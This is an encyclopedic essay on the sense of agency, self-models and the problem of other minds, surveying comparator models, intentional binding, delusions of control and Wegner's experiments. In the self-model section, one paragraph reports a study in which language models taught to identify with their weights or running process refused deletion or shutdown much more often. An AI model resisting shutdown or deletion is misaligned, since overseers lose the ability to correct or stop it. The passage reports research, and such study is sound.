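# Self-models, the sense of agency, and the problem of other minds

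## Control, the sense of control, and the report of it

The sense of agency is the experience or judgement that one is bringing about an action and its effects. A woman who presses a switch and sees the room light up has this sense, usually without noticing it. The term is fairly new, but Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the first discussion of such an experience to the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who died in 1824. The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know, or justifiably believe, that others have minds. The experiments on the sense of agency come from psychology and neuroscience, and the arguments about other minds come mostly from philosophy, but both start from an agent who seems to have some access to her own actions that she doesn't have to anyone else's.

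When a woman says "I turned on the light", three separate things are normally true: she controlled the switch, she sensed that she was controlling it, and she is now reporting it. People don't usually distinguish between these in ordinary speech because they rarely occur separately.

### Agency and control

Agency is the capacity to act in a way that depends on one's goals or reasons. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires of an agent, but most have taken human intentional action as their model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents a standard conception, on which an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description or follows in the right way from something intentional. For example, a man who turns on the light may unknowingly alert a burglar. On this view, alerting the burglar is still something he did, because he turned on the light intentionally.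 The standard theory adds that the man's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause his movement in the right way.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that anyone who starts from intentional action will struggle to give a positive account of simpler agents. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, count even a bacterium as an agent, because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that keeps it alive. Artificial systems are not agents by that measure, because they have no metabolism to maintain. Other definitions do not require metabolism. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on language models (programs that learn from text to produce text), defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. The definition requires causal evidence that the objective organises the behaviour,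 but does not require consciousness.

Control is narrower than agency and easier to test. An agent controls an action when it depends on her goals or intentions, so that different ones would have led to a different action. Suppose a driver turns left because she wants to get to the station, but would have turned right if she had wanted to go home. She controls the turn. Her passenger may want to get to the station just as much, but he doesn't control the turn, because the car would have gone left whatever he wanted.

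A movement can depend on an intention without being an action. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for the standard theory, imagined a climber who holds another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. He would have held on without the intention, but the slip was not something he did. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it takes for an intention to cause a movement in the "right way", and have not settled on one. The definition of control therefore refers to the dependence of an *action*, which excludes the climber's slip without explaining why it isn't an action.

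Control is also always control over something, and much confusion comes from not saying what. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes agency over a decision, over the bodily movement that carries it out, and over the outcome in the world. Someone can have one without the next. For example, a person who resolves to keep quiet in a meeting makes a decision without moving. In an example from Haggard, a person who clicks a button on a travel website controls a finger directly, but controls an overseas trip only through a long chain of other people and machines.

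### Four combinations

Control and the sense of control can vary separately. Each cell of the table below concerns one event, and control over that event only.

| | Senses control | Does not sense control |
|---|---|---|
| **Has control** | A cook stirs a sauce and feels that she is stirring it | A commuter steers round a familiar bend with his mind on a quarrel |
| **Lacks control** | A pedestrian presses a crossing button that has no effect on the signal, and feels that she stopped the traffic | A passenger lurches forward when the bus brakes |

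The pedestrian's mistake is what Haggard calls a false positive. A similar error is better documented in gambling. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) cites the finding that people bet more when they start the bet themselves than when somebody else does, although the odds are the same. They control the start of the bet but not its outcome, yet their sense of control seems to extend to both. Illness and laboratory experiments produce stranger false positives, and false negatives too.

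The case of the commuter is more open to dispute, because he may sense that he is steering and merely pay no attention to it. *From action intentions to action effects*, a paper on how the sense of agency arises, grants that people rarely have an intense experience of agency and mostly notice it when an action goes wrong. Carruthers (2014), in *What makes us conscious of our own agency?*, goes further and doubts that a conscious sense of agency accompanies every action. He compares it to a demonstration with a playing card. If you stare at a point on the wall and slowly bring the card in from one side at arm's length, you can't see its colour and number until it is within two or three degrees of the point. This surprises most people, who suppose that they see the edges of a scene as clearly as the middle because every object they check looks clear once they turn to it. The sense of agency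 may work the same way, so that the commuter finds it whenever he checks and concludes that it was there all along.

A driver going home out of habit still controls the car. Defenders of the standard theory point out that his habitual movements serve a longer-term intention, which is to get home. If he had meant to go elsewhere, he would usually have taken another road. But commuters who mean to stop at the chemist's sometimes find themselves in their own driveway, so the route does not depend entirely on the intention. Control can be partial, and so can the sense of it. Haggard notes that people feel more or less in control of a machine, a horse or their own life.

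A report of control can vary independently of both control and the sense of control. A self-report is a statement, or other deliberate signal, by which a system describes its own states or actions. There may be no report at all, as when the cook never mentions the sauce. A report may also be false, as when a boy aims a ball at a window, feels himself aim it, and then denies doing it. Asked whether he braked at the bend, the commuter will probably answer "I must have", which is true, but he has inferred it rather than remembered it. A man who trips on the pavement may break into a jog to hide his embarrassment and tell his friends that he felt like a run. He is then reporting control of a stumble that he neither controlled nor felt he controlled.

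### The arm that somebody else lifts

People easily confuse the sense of agency with the sense of ownership, which is the sense that a moving body part is one's own. The usual way to separate them comes from Gallagher's *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000). When a physician moves a patient's arm, the patient feels her own arm move but has no sense of causing the movement. The same is true of someone whose whole body is pushed from behind. But when a person reaches for a cup, the two senses coincide and she cannot tell them apart, which may be why people so readily treat the owner of a movement as its author.

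Gallagher applies the distinction to thinking as well. Some people with schizophrenia say that someone else put thoughts into their minds; one patient attributed hers to "this chap, Chris". Gallagher's interpretation is that the patient still has the sense that the thoughts occur in her own stream of consciousness but has lost the sense of producing them. Philosophers dispute the details, but the distinction at least lets us understand a description that would otherwise sound like a contradiction.

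### Feeling, judgement and awareness

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is an immediate, automatic, non-conceptual registration that one is or is not the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who was responsible, which draws on the feeling as well as on context, background beliefs and social norms. Someone who hears a door slam behind her and knows she is alone in the house may judge that she must have knocked it, without feeling that she did.

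Researchers measure judgements of agency by asking people. The feeling of agency is harder to measure, and the most common indirect method uses an illusion of timing. In the original experiment, people pressed a key, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and they used a rotating clock hand to judge when one or the other had occurred. They judged the press to be slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when either occurred alone, so the gap seemed shorter than it was. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding. It did not occur when the movement was passive, and many psychologists treat it as a sign of the feeling of agency.

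Experimenters can use both measures to look for cases where feeling and judgement disagree. Didion and colleagues found one in an everyday activity, telling a computer to do something. In their first study, participants gave a general instruction by pressing the space bar or a specific one by pressing one of four arrow keys. The computer then spoke a command in a synthetic voice, and an outcome followed. A second study turned the task into a game to make the outcome meaningful to participants, and also asked for their judgements. Participants showed a sense of agency over the computer's immediate response. The timing measure showed none for the final outcome, but participants judged that they had caused it when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

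The study is good evidence that the two measures diverge, but whether the participants lacked a feeling is less certain, because that depends on what the timing measure tracks. Synofzik and colleagues point to evidence that binding may track causation in general rather than agency, and Kong reports that explicit ratings and implicit measures often fail to correlate.

"Feeling" is also an awkward word for an automatic registration, which need not be felt. A system has a functional sense of agency if it registers that it acted and can use that information. It has a conscious one if there is something it is like for it to act. Synofzik and colleagues observe that crickets can tell sensory events they produce from those with outside causes, and crickets probably do this without concepts. This is a functional ability, and it leaves open whether acting is like anything for a cricket.

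Carruthers complains that the main theories explain how a representation of one's own agency arises but not what makes anyone aware of it. He objects to two simple answers. One is that the representation becomes conscious when the subject attends to it, but attention does not in general suffice for awareness. The other is that it becomes conscious when the subject can put it into words, but there is evidence of a sense of agency in the great apes, which cannot do so. He leaves open more complicated answers, such as that a representation is conscious when many mental processes can use it at once. The point about apes also matters for self-reports, because it means that a creature may be aware of its agency but unable to report it.

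Even conscious experiences of agency are hard to classify. *The sense of agency*, a philosophical chapter, argues that they are a kind of perception rather than beliefs or part of acting itself.

### What a self-model is

A self-model is a representation that a system has of its own body, states or behaviour. This definition is deliberately wide and includes very simple models. A person who reaches for a cup has to convert the cup's position relative to her eyes into a position relative to her hand, and *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) attributes this conversion to an internal model of the body. Such a model can come from movement alone. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) describes bodies made of simple blocks, each of which recovers the pattern of its own connections by moving. A single block can only be pushed about, but two blocks connected by a joint can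 also move relative to each other, and this difference gives the body a first way to distinguish itself from the world.

Higher-level self-models represent the body's internal condition, including the signals from the organs that help keep the body's state within narrow limits, and models at a still higher level cover a person's whole life. Gallagher distinguishes a minimal self, the immediate subject of experience with no extension in time, from a narrative self, which has a past and a future and consists of the stories that a person and others tell about her. The narrative self includes what people would ordinarily call a description of their own character. The philosopher Metzinger, whose self-model theory of subjectivity made the term "self-model" familiar, is concerned instead with the *experience* of being a self. A system can meet the bare definition of having a self-model without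 this guaranteeing that it has any such experience.

A language model's self-description can shape its behaviour without being accurate. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on plain statements of what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, the numbers that training fixes; another that it was the process currently running; others that they were a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgements. The "weights" versions rejected a proposal to delete their weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and the "running process" versions rejected a shutdown of the process 52 points more often. For "goal" versions the rise was only 8 points. Since the same five models could take on any of these self-conceptions, the change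 in behaviour is not evidence that the one they were taught was correct.

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models to describe themselves and gave each description to other models as instructions. They compared the choices of the reader and the author, the model that wrote the description, on 110 questions with two options, scoring the match from 0 to 1. Without any description, a fresh copy of the author scored 0.979 and unrelated models scored about 0.89. Reading the author's self-description did not raise the unrelated models' scores on average, while reading a plain list of the author's answers raised them to about 0.96. Giving the description to the author's own copies lowered their score to 0.918. Babu and colleagues caution that a description can fail as instructions without being false. When a model wrote its description under an explicit policy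 from the experimenters, the description did bring readers' choices closer to the author's, so readers could follow a self-description that specified the right things.

### Knowing oneself and knowing others

People seem to know that they are lifting an arm without having to watch it. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work, along with Davidson's, established the standard conception of action, held that people know their own actions without observation or inference. Similarly, people suppose that they are aware of their own bodies in a way that they are not aware of a rock or a tree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* attributes most of the philosophical interest in the subject to this supposed difference.

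We can only watch another person's arm move, and Haggard gives a physiological basis for the difference between this and moving our own. The sense of agency depends on a copy of the command that the brain sends to the muscles and on the sensations that come back from the moving limb. Only the person who moves has access to these signals. The difference is not total, since a meta-analysis he cites found intentional binding for other people's actions too, though significantly less than for one's own. Some philosophers therefore suppose that the mind represents an action in the same way whoever performs it, and that a further process then assigns it to oneself or to another.

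Each person seems to know her own agency from within, and other people's only through what they do and say. If her knowledge from within is as good as it seems, it should reveal whether she really controls what she does. She also needs some reason to believe that other people have minds at all, if their behavior is all she has to go on. A solipsist, who holds that only his own mind exists or can be known to exist, thinks she has no such reason.

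The agent does not always know more about her control than an onlooker does, though. Control depends on what would have happened if the agent had intended something else, and an onlooker can sometimes test that, for example by asking the commuter to take another road and seeing whether the car turns. Courts routinely judge from the outside. A defendant may plead not guilty because she had no sense of having caused the harm. The jurors have only her conduct and testimony to go on, and they may still find, despite her own report, that she did it.

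## How predicting one's own movements produces a sense of agency

Since the 1980s the leading explanation of the sense of agency has been the comparator model, in which the brain uses a copy of its command to the muscles to predict the sensations from the moving limb, then checks whether the prediction was right. The model grew out of research on how animals see a steady world while their eyes move. Psychologists later extended it to reaching, tickling, delusions and the effects of actions outside the body, such as a doorbell ringing. Much of the current disagreement is about how well it applies to these cases.

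### From command to attribution

When you glance to the left, the image of the room slides across your retina, but the room seems to stay still. If you press lightly on the side of an open eye, the room appears to jump. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eyes to predict how far the image will slide, then subtracts that prediction from what the retina delivers, as Haggard recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Pressing on the eye involves no such command, so the brain has no prediction to subtract.

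The neuropsychologist Chris Frith and his colleagues applied the same idea to bodily action. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. Her motor system starts from the position her hand should end up in and computes a motor command, the pattern of muscle contractions that will take it there. The command goes to her muscles, and a copy of it, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, a mechanism in the brain that predicts the sensory results of a motor command. Here it predicts a stretch at the elbow and the sight of a hand moving to the right. When the sensations arrive, the comparator compares them with the prediction. If the difference is close to zero, she has a sense of agency for the movement. If it is large, something else must have contributed, such as a friend who nudged her elbow. If the friend lifts her relaxed arm, there is no command and no prediction, so all the sensations count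 as coming from outside.

The model adds little to what the brain must do anyway. The brain needs such a comparison because it can use the difference to correct a movement that is going wrong and to improve the next prediction. A robot could sort events in the same way, but this would not show that it had a sense of agency.

### A cursor that lags

A simple case shows how the comparison works. A man moves a mouse to the right at 20 centimetres per second, and a cursor on a screen covers the same distance as his hand. Half a second after he starts, his forward model predicts that the cursor will be 10 centimetres from its starting point. The computer, however, shows the cursor with a delay, so he sees it where it should have been a little earlier. Neither predictions nor senses are exact, so let the comparator tolerate a difference of up to 3 centimetres. (The numbers are invented.)

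| Delay | Predicted position | Actual position | Difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm | Self |
| 50 ms | 10 cm | 9 cm | 1 cm | Self |
| 100 ms | 10 cm | 8 cm | 2 cm | Self |
| 200 ms | 10 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm | Other |
| 300 ms | 10 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | Other |

The difference is the speed of the hand multiplied by the delay, so the attribution changes at 150 milliseconds. If he moved at half the speed, it would change at 300 milliseconds. The sharp limit is a simplification, since in most versions of the model the sense of agency fades gradually as the difference grows.

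The forward model can also learn. If the delay stays at 200 milliseconds for long enough, the man should come to expect the cursor at 6 centimetres, and the difference should shrink back towards zero. Something similar happens with touch. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, people who had repeatedly felt their own touch arrive late found the late touch less ticklish than before.

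### Why people cannot tickle themselves

If the brain subtracts predicted sensations, a touch people produce themselves should feel weaker than the same touch from someone else. *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested this with two robots. Participants moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and the other robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on their right palm. They rated these strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than strokes a robot delivered without their input.

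The experimenters then altered the link between the robots so that the stroke came up to 300 milliseconds late or ran in a different direction from the left hand's movement. The longer the delay and the greater the change in direction, the more ticklish the stroke felt. Participants moved their left hand in the same way throughout, so the effect depends on whether the touch arrives when and where the movement should have produced it, not on a general numbing of the skin during movement. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000) attributes the effect to a forward model.

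The same group also scanned the brains of six volunteers and found that the areas that process touch responded less to strokes the volunteers produced themselves. Part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, was less active when a movement produced a touch than when it did not. The researchers proposed that the prediction arises there.

All this is good evidence for a forward model, but feeling a touch less strongly is not the same as having a sense of agency. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) point out in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that a better match weakens the sensation but is supposed to strengthen the sense of agency. Haggard raises a related puzzle. People do experience what they bring about, but the comparator's output is zero when everything goes as predicted, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive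 experience. The brain might also register that there was a match, and the sense of agency might come from this further signal, but the tickling experiments don't test this.

### Binding an action to its effect

Intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the gap between a key press and the tone it causes, seems closer to agency itself. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) measured it in nine people. Compared with trials in which each event occurred alone, participants judged the press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the 250-millisecond interval seemed about a quarter shorter.

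The experimenters then made the participants' fingers twitch with a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, and again played a tone 250 milliseconds later. This time the effect reversed, and participants judged the twitch to be 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed longer. A pulse elsewhere on the head, which made a click but no twitch, left the perceived interval almost unchanged.

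Binding also depended on how predictable the tone was. Twelve other people pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block of trials, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delays came in random order, the shift was 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay, and there was no shift towards the press at the longer ones. Haggard and colleagues suggested that a forward model contributes to the effect.

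The experimenters acknowledged that the contrast with the twitch may be partly due to the strangeness of a magnetic pulse. Later experimenters who used machines to move people's fingers found that binding was weaker but not reversed. This raised the possibility that binding depends less on intention than on cause and effect.

*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) tested that possibility in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it in a replay of their own earlier movements, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the virtual hand as when they pressed the button, but in a follow-up, participants reported more agency over their own presses.

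*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) did not reproduce this result. In its first experiment, 26 people judged intervals that averaged 467 milliseconds. Their average estimate was 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 335 when a virtual hand pressed it and 308 when it moved by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann had grouped intervals of the same length together because they suspected that random ordering in the original experiment had pulled all the estimates towards the middle of the range and hidden a difference. But binding was still stronger for people's own presses when they returned to random order, so the ordering doesn't explain the disagreement. *The Power of Suggestion* also supports a link between binding and agency, because it found weaker binding when a hypnotic suggestion made people's own actions feel involuntary.

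Binding most plausibly has more than one source. People bind events that they merely take to be cause and effect, and they usually bind them more tightly when the cause is their own action. If so, binding is a sign of agency only when it differs between conditions that match in everything but the action, and experimenters disagree about whether they have achieved that match.

### Moving a finger and ringing a bell

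In binding experiments, as in most experiments on the sense of agency, participants report on a tone, a line or a cursor. Christensen and Grünbaum argue that agency over such external events is different from agency over a movement, and that the comparator model is plausible only for movements. The same press of a finger may ring a doorbell or switch on a light, so a copy of the motor command can't by itself predict which will happen. Someone who turns a car key expects the engine to hum, but only because she knows something about cars and how long they take to start. A forward model can learn from a lifetime of bending the same elbow how that movement feels, but it is less clear how it could contain knowledge of engines.

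People can learn to expect arbitrary effects. In *The case for the comparator model*, Carruthers (2010) describes experiments by Sato and Yasuda in which participants learned that each of two buttons produced a different tone. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far they had produced the tone they heard. They gave 100 when it was the tone they expected, and significantly less when it was wrong or late. In another experiment, the button did nothing, and the computer played a tone at each person's usual reaction time. When the tone coincided with their press, participants tended to say they had produced it. These findings support the idea that a match between expectation and event produces a sense of agency, but they don't show that the expectation came from a motor command rather than from what people had learned about the buttons.

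For movements, Christensen and Grünbaum propose a motor-signal model, which is simpler than the comparator model. On their model, the motor command or its copy is enough to make a movement feel like one's own. Comparing it with the returning sensations may adjust the feeling when something goes wrong, but does not create it. The two models differ in what they predict when someone prepares a movement but does not make it, and a machine then moves her in just the way she had prepared. If the sense of agency comes from a match between predicted and actual sensations, she should feel that she moved.

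Two experiments were designed to produce this illusion. In the first, nine people lifted an index finger when a green light came on and kept still when a yellow one did, while a mechanical hand lifted the finger for them on half of the trials. Forearm sensors recorded whether their own muscles had been active. In 3,600 trials, participants claimed only 11 times to have moved on a yellow light when they had not, and they did so more often when the machine had *not* lifted the finger. In the second experiment, 14 people prepared to lift one finger but on some trials had to switch to another at the last moment, while the machine lifted the finger they had originally prepared. They did not claim the machine's movements as their own in this experiment either.

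The figure of 11 in 3,600 overstates the strength of the result, because only about 720 of those trials had a yellow light and the machine lifted the finger in roughly half of them. The machine's timing is a more serious problem, as Christensen and Grünbaum recognise. People's reaction times vary, so the machine often moved the finger somewhat earlier or later than they would have moved it themselves. If a delay of 100 milliseconds is enough to make one's own touch more ticklish, a comparator could have detected the discrepancy and prevented the illusion.

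In *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, Veillette (2025) used electrical stimulation to contract people's muscles shortly before they would have moved by themselves, and adjusted the timing as the experiment went on. With the right timing, people regularly claimed to have made movements that the stimulator had caused, and early brain responses to the stimulation predicted which movements they would claim as their own.

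People can therefore have illusions of agency over movement. This removes one argument against the comparator, but it doesn't refute the motor-signal model, because these people were about to move and their own commands may already have been under way. However, the timing of an otherwise identical twitch affected whether people said they had caused it, which counts against the simplest version of that model, in which the returning sensations make no difference. Veillette doubts that predicting the *content* of a sensation can be the whole basis of agency, because a brain must work out which sensations its actions caused before it can learn what those actions feel like. He suggests that it does this partly by timing.

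### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia say that an outside force is moving their limbs. The comparator model became a theory of agency largely because it promised to explain such delusions of control. In Frith's account, the patient forms an intention and carries it out normally, but has no proper access to the prediction of what the movement will feel like. The sensations then feel unexpected, as they would if somebody else had lifted the arm. Because the movements are not obviously abnormal, Frith and his colleagues concluded that the patient's motor system still uses the prediction, but that the patient is not aware of it.

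Carruthers reviews evidence from patients with delusions of control. Frith and Done had people play a shooting game with a joystick, and sometimes changed the joystick's directions so that players made mistakes. The bullet was invisible for the first two seconds, so to correct a mistake in that time, players had to know what their hand had done without seeing the result. Patients with delusions of control were less likely to make these early corrections than other patients and healthy people. In a later study, patients with delusions of control or related symptoms found their own strokes on the palm just as ticklish as an experimenter's. We would expect both results if the patients' predictions of their own movements were missing or unavailable.

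Other evidence fits less well. Daprati and colleagues showed people a moving hand on a screen that was either their own or an experimenter's, and asked whose it was. Patients with delusions of control or hallucinated voices made more mistakes than other participants, mostly when the experimenter made the same movement as they did. But they mistook the experimenter's hand for their own, while someone who believes that others control his movements might be expected to make the opposite mistake. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe, which helps process signals from the body, also mistake the experimenter's hand for their own, and they show no other sign of a weakened sense of agency.

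Carruthers answers that over-claiming and the delusion have a common cause. Without the prediction, a patient knows less accurately what his hand has just done, so he is less able to notice that the hand on the screen moved slightly differently. The patients with parietal damage fail instead because they lack feedback from the limb. The answer is reasonable, but Carruthers had to add it to the model afterwards. He also warns that many of the studies grouped patients with delusions of control with patients who heard voices or believed that others were inserting thoughts into their minds, so it is uncertain whose deficit the experimenters measured.

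A missing prediction might explain why an arm movement feels strange to the patient, but not why he concludes that a particular person or force caused it, instead of thinking that something is wrong with his arm. Better experiments on prediction would not close this further gap in the explanation.

Frith originally wanted the same mechanism to explain inserted thoughts. Philosophers largely rejected this part of the theory, for a reason set out in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025). Predicting how an arm will feel is different from feeling it, but predicting that one will think a certain thought arguably already involves thinking it, which leaves nothing to compare. The paper tries to explain both action and thought with a single mechanism by treating agency as a process that unfolds over time. It proposes that a person feels that she is acting as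 she gradually reduces prediction errors, as when walking on loose rocks, and that the same could be true when she keeps to a line of thought. The proposal removes a conceptual objection to Frith's theory, but experimenters would still have to show that thinking involves such a process.

### How much the comparator can explain alone

In his 2010 defence of the model, Carruthers says the clearest refutation would be someone who has a sense of agency for a movement but represents neither the predicted nor the actual sensations. He argues that the supposed examples don't fit this description.

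In one experiment, people drew a line with a hidden hand while a computer tilted the line on the screen. They corrected for tilts of 5 or 10 degrees without being able to report them, and still felt that the action was theirs. Critics concluded that the sense of agency does not require the actual sensations. Carruthers replies that participants could not have corrected for the tilt unless their brains had represented those sensations, and that the comparator can check them against predicted sensations without the person being aware of them.

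A second example is I.W., a man who lost touch and the sense of limb position after an infection, yet still seems to feel in control of his body. Carruthers points out that I.W. normally gets visual feedback by watching his movements. When researchers hid his hands behind a screen and asked him to retell a cartoon, he made 14 gestures in 20 seconds and only then announced that he was starting to use his hands. He evidently had no sense of agency for the gestures he had already made, as the comparator model would predict.

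Phantom limbs are harder to explain, because some people feel that they can move an amputated arm even though it sends back no sensations. Carruthers suggests that the brain mistakes other signals for feedback from the arm. When one patient was touched on the cheek, he also felt a touch on his missing thumb. Carruthers admits that this mistake could explain only the feeling of touch so far, not the feeling of movement.

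His defence requires that a visual match is sometimes enough for a sense of agency, even when the other senses disagree or provide no information. But in Sato and Yasuda's experiment, an unexpected sound reduced the sense of agency although everything looked normal. The comparator model doesn't specify when each sense should count.

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen's two-step account distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling arises from several cues, whose weights depend on the situation. One of these cues is the output of the comparator, which compares predicted with actual sensory feedback. The account can accommodate experiments in which participants felt some control over movements they had not made, including those behind Daniel Wegner's theory that people infer their own will.

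Later versions use a general rule of cue integration, in which each cue is weighted in proportion to its reliability. Suppose two cues give estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with typical errors (standard deviations) of σ₁ and σ₂. The combined estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁. If the errors are independent, this weighting gives the smallest typical error.

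Suppose a woman shares control of a cursor with a colleague and has to judge how much of its movement is hers. The match between predicted and actual movement suggests 80 per cent, with a typical error of 10 points. What the experimenter told her suggests 30 per cent, with a typical error of 20. If she weights each cue by its reliability, the inverse square of its error, the reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Her combined estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent. If her fingers are numb with cold and the typical error of the first cue rises to 40 points, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. Her estimate drops to 40 per cent, although neither cue's figure has changed. A patient whose predictions were unreliable would likewise depend more on what he saw and believed, which might explain why he claims a stranger's hand as his own.

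Haggard describes an experiment that fits this general picture but did not test the exact formula. When a tone usually followed a key press, people judged the press to be later even on trials without a tone, so they must have been relying on prediction. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only if the tone actually occurred, so the tone must have changed their impression of the press afterwards. People thus seem to rely on prediction when it is dependable and otherwise use hindsight.

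In 2010 Carruthers preferred the comparator model because the weighting account seemed impossible to refute. If someone had a sense of agency when a cue was absent, defenders of the weighting account could always say that the cue had a weight of zero. In *A Metacognitive Model of the Feeling of Agency over Bodily Actions* he accepts that the weighting account has since become more testable and that the comparator model is no longer the best supported. His replacement uses two cues: how smoothly the movement went, which depends on the comparator, and whether the outcome matched what the person had set out to do. The cursor example shows why some concern about testing remains. Unless experimenters measure the reliability of each cue separately, they can choose weights to fit almost any result.

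Prediction remains central to all these accounts except the simplest motor-signal model. Researchers now mainly study what else contributes to the sense of agency, and whether agency over movements and agency over outcomes need separate explanations. The older experiments conflict. In some, people who reached their goal felt in control even when the cursor had lagged behind their hand. In others, such as one by Metcalfe and Greene, people's ratings of control depended mostly on how closely the cursor followed their hand, and little on how many targets they appeared to hit.

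Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, tried to compare the two more fairly. Forty people used a lever to throw a virtual ball at a target. They threw twice in each trial, and in one of the throws the computer altered either the movement they saw or the ball's path. They then chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence. On average, their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for movements and for the ball. But how well a person's confidence tracked accuracy for movements did not reliably predict how well it did so for the ball, and their brains' electrical activity also differed between the two conditions. Charalampaki and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory, and a correlation is easy to miss with forty people. If the finding holds up, someone who is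 very good at telling whether she is moving her own arm may be a poor judge of whether she is controlling the ball.

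## When people feel control they lack, or lack the feeling of control they have

The comparator model and its rivals mostly explain the sense of agency through the brain's control of movement. The psychologist Daniel Wegner explained it through the ordinary reasoning people use to work out what caused what. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret one of their own thoughts as its cause. If so, people should sometimes feel they did things they didn't do, and sometimes do things without feeling they did them. Wegner collected cases of both kinds and came to describe conscious will as an illusion.

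### Inferring that one did it

Wegner and Wheatley suggest that you would start to feel you were moving a tree branch if, on a windless day, it moved just after you thought it would, and then did so again after you looked away and back. They suggest that people are in much the same position with their own arms and legs.

The feeling would disappear if the branch moved before you thought of it, if you thought of the branch and something else moved, or if you noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley therefore give three conditions for the experience of will. The thought must come shortly before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency), and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). People use similar cues to judge that one billiard ball has moved another. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, contrasts this general-purpose inference with the comparator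 model's reliance on motor prediction.

People can infer that a thought caused an action even when it did not. On Wegner and Wheatley's account, unconscious processes produce the thought, and other unconscious processes, which may or may not be connected to the first, produce the action. The person is aware of neither set of processes and infers that the thought caused the action. Someone who believed that a falling barometer causes storms would make the same kind of mistake, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

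Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, accepts that the three conditions affect how much control people report, but doubts that they are either sufficient or necessary. Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, lost the sense of where her limbs were and learned to move by watching them. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she felt disembodied. A guitarist may play a fast passage without thinking of each note beforehand and still feel that she is the one playing. Wegner could reply that the guitarist does feel less will over each note, but it's hard to see how he could explain Christina without giving bodily sensations a larger role.

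### The "I Spy" experiment

To test the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel that they had done something another person did. Each of 51 students sat facing what seemed to be a second participant but was someone working for the experimenters. The two put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a photograph from the children's book *I Spy*, which showed about 50 toys. After about 30 seconds they heard music, their cue to stop the cursor within a few seconds. Each then marked on a line how far they had intended the stop, from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

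Both wore headphones. The student heard a word on each trial, such as "swan", and believed the partner was hearing different words, but the partner was hearing instructions. On four trials, the instructions were to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop it there at a set moment. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the partner let the student decide where to stop.

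The students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52. The rating was about 45 when the word came long before the stop or just after it, and about 60 when it came 1 or 5 seconds before. Stops the students were free to make averaged 56. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a well-timed thought can make people feel they willed an action that the thought did not cause.

They also checked whether hearing "swan" had led students to push the cursor towards the swan themselves. On the free trials, students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named. When the word named something not in the picture, they stopped 7.83 centimetres from the toys used for comparison. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the students probably contributed little to the forced stops.

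The result is statistically fragile. The partner could not always force the stop as planned, so each timing had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The effect of timing was significant, but not by a wide margin.

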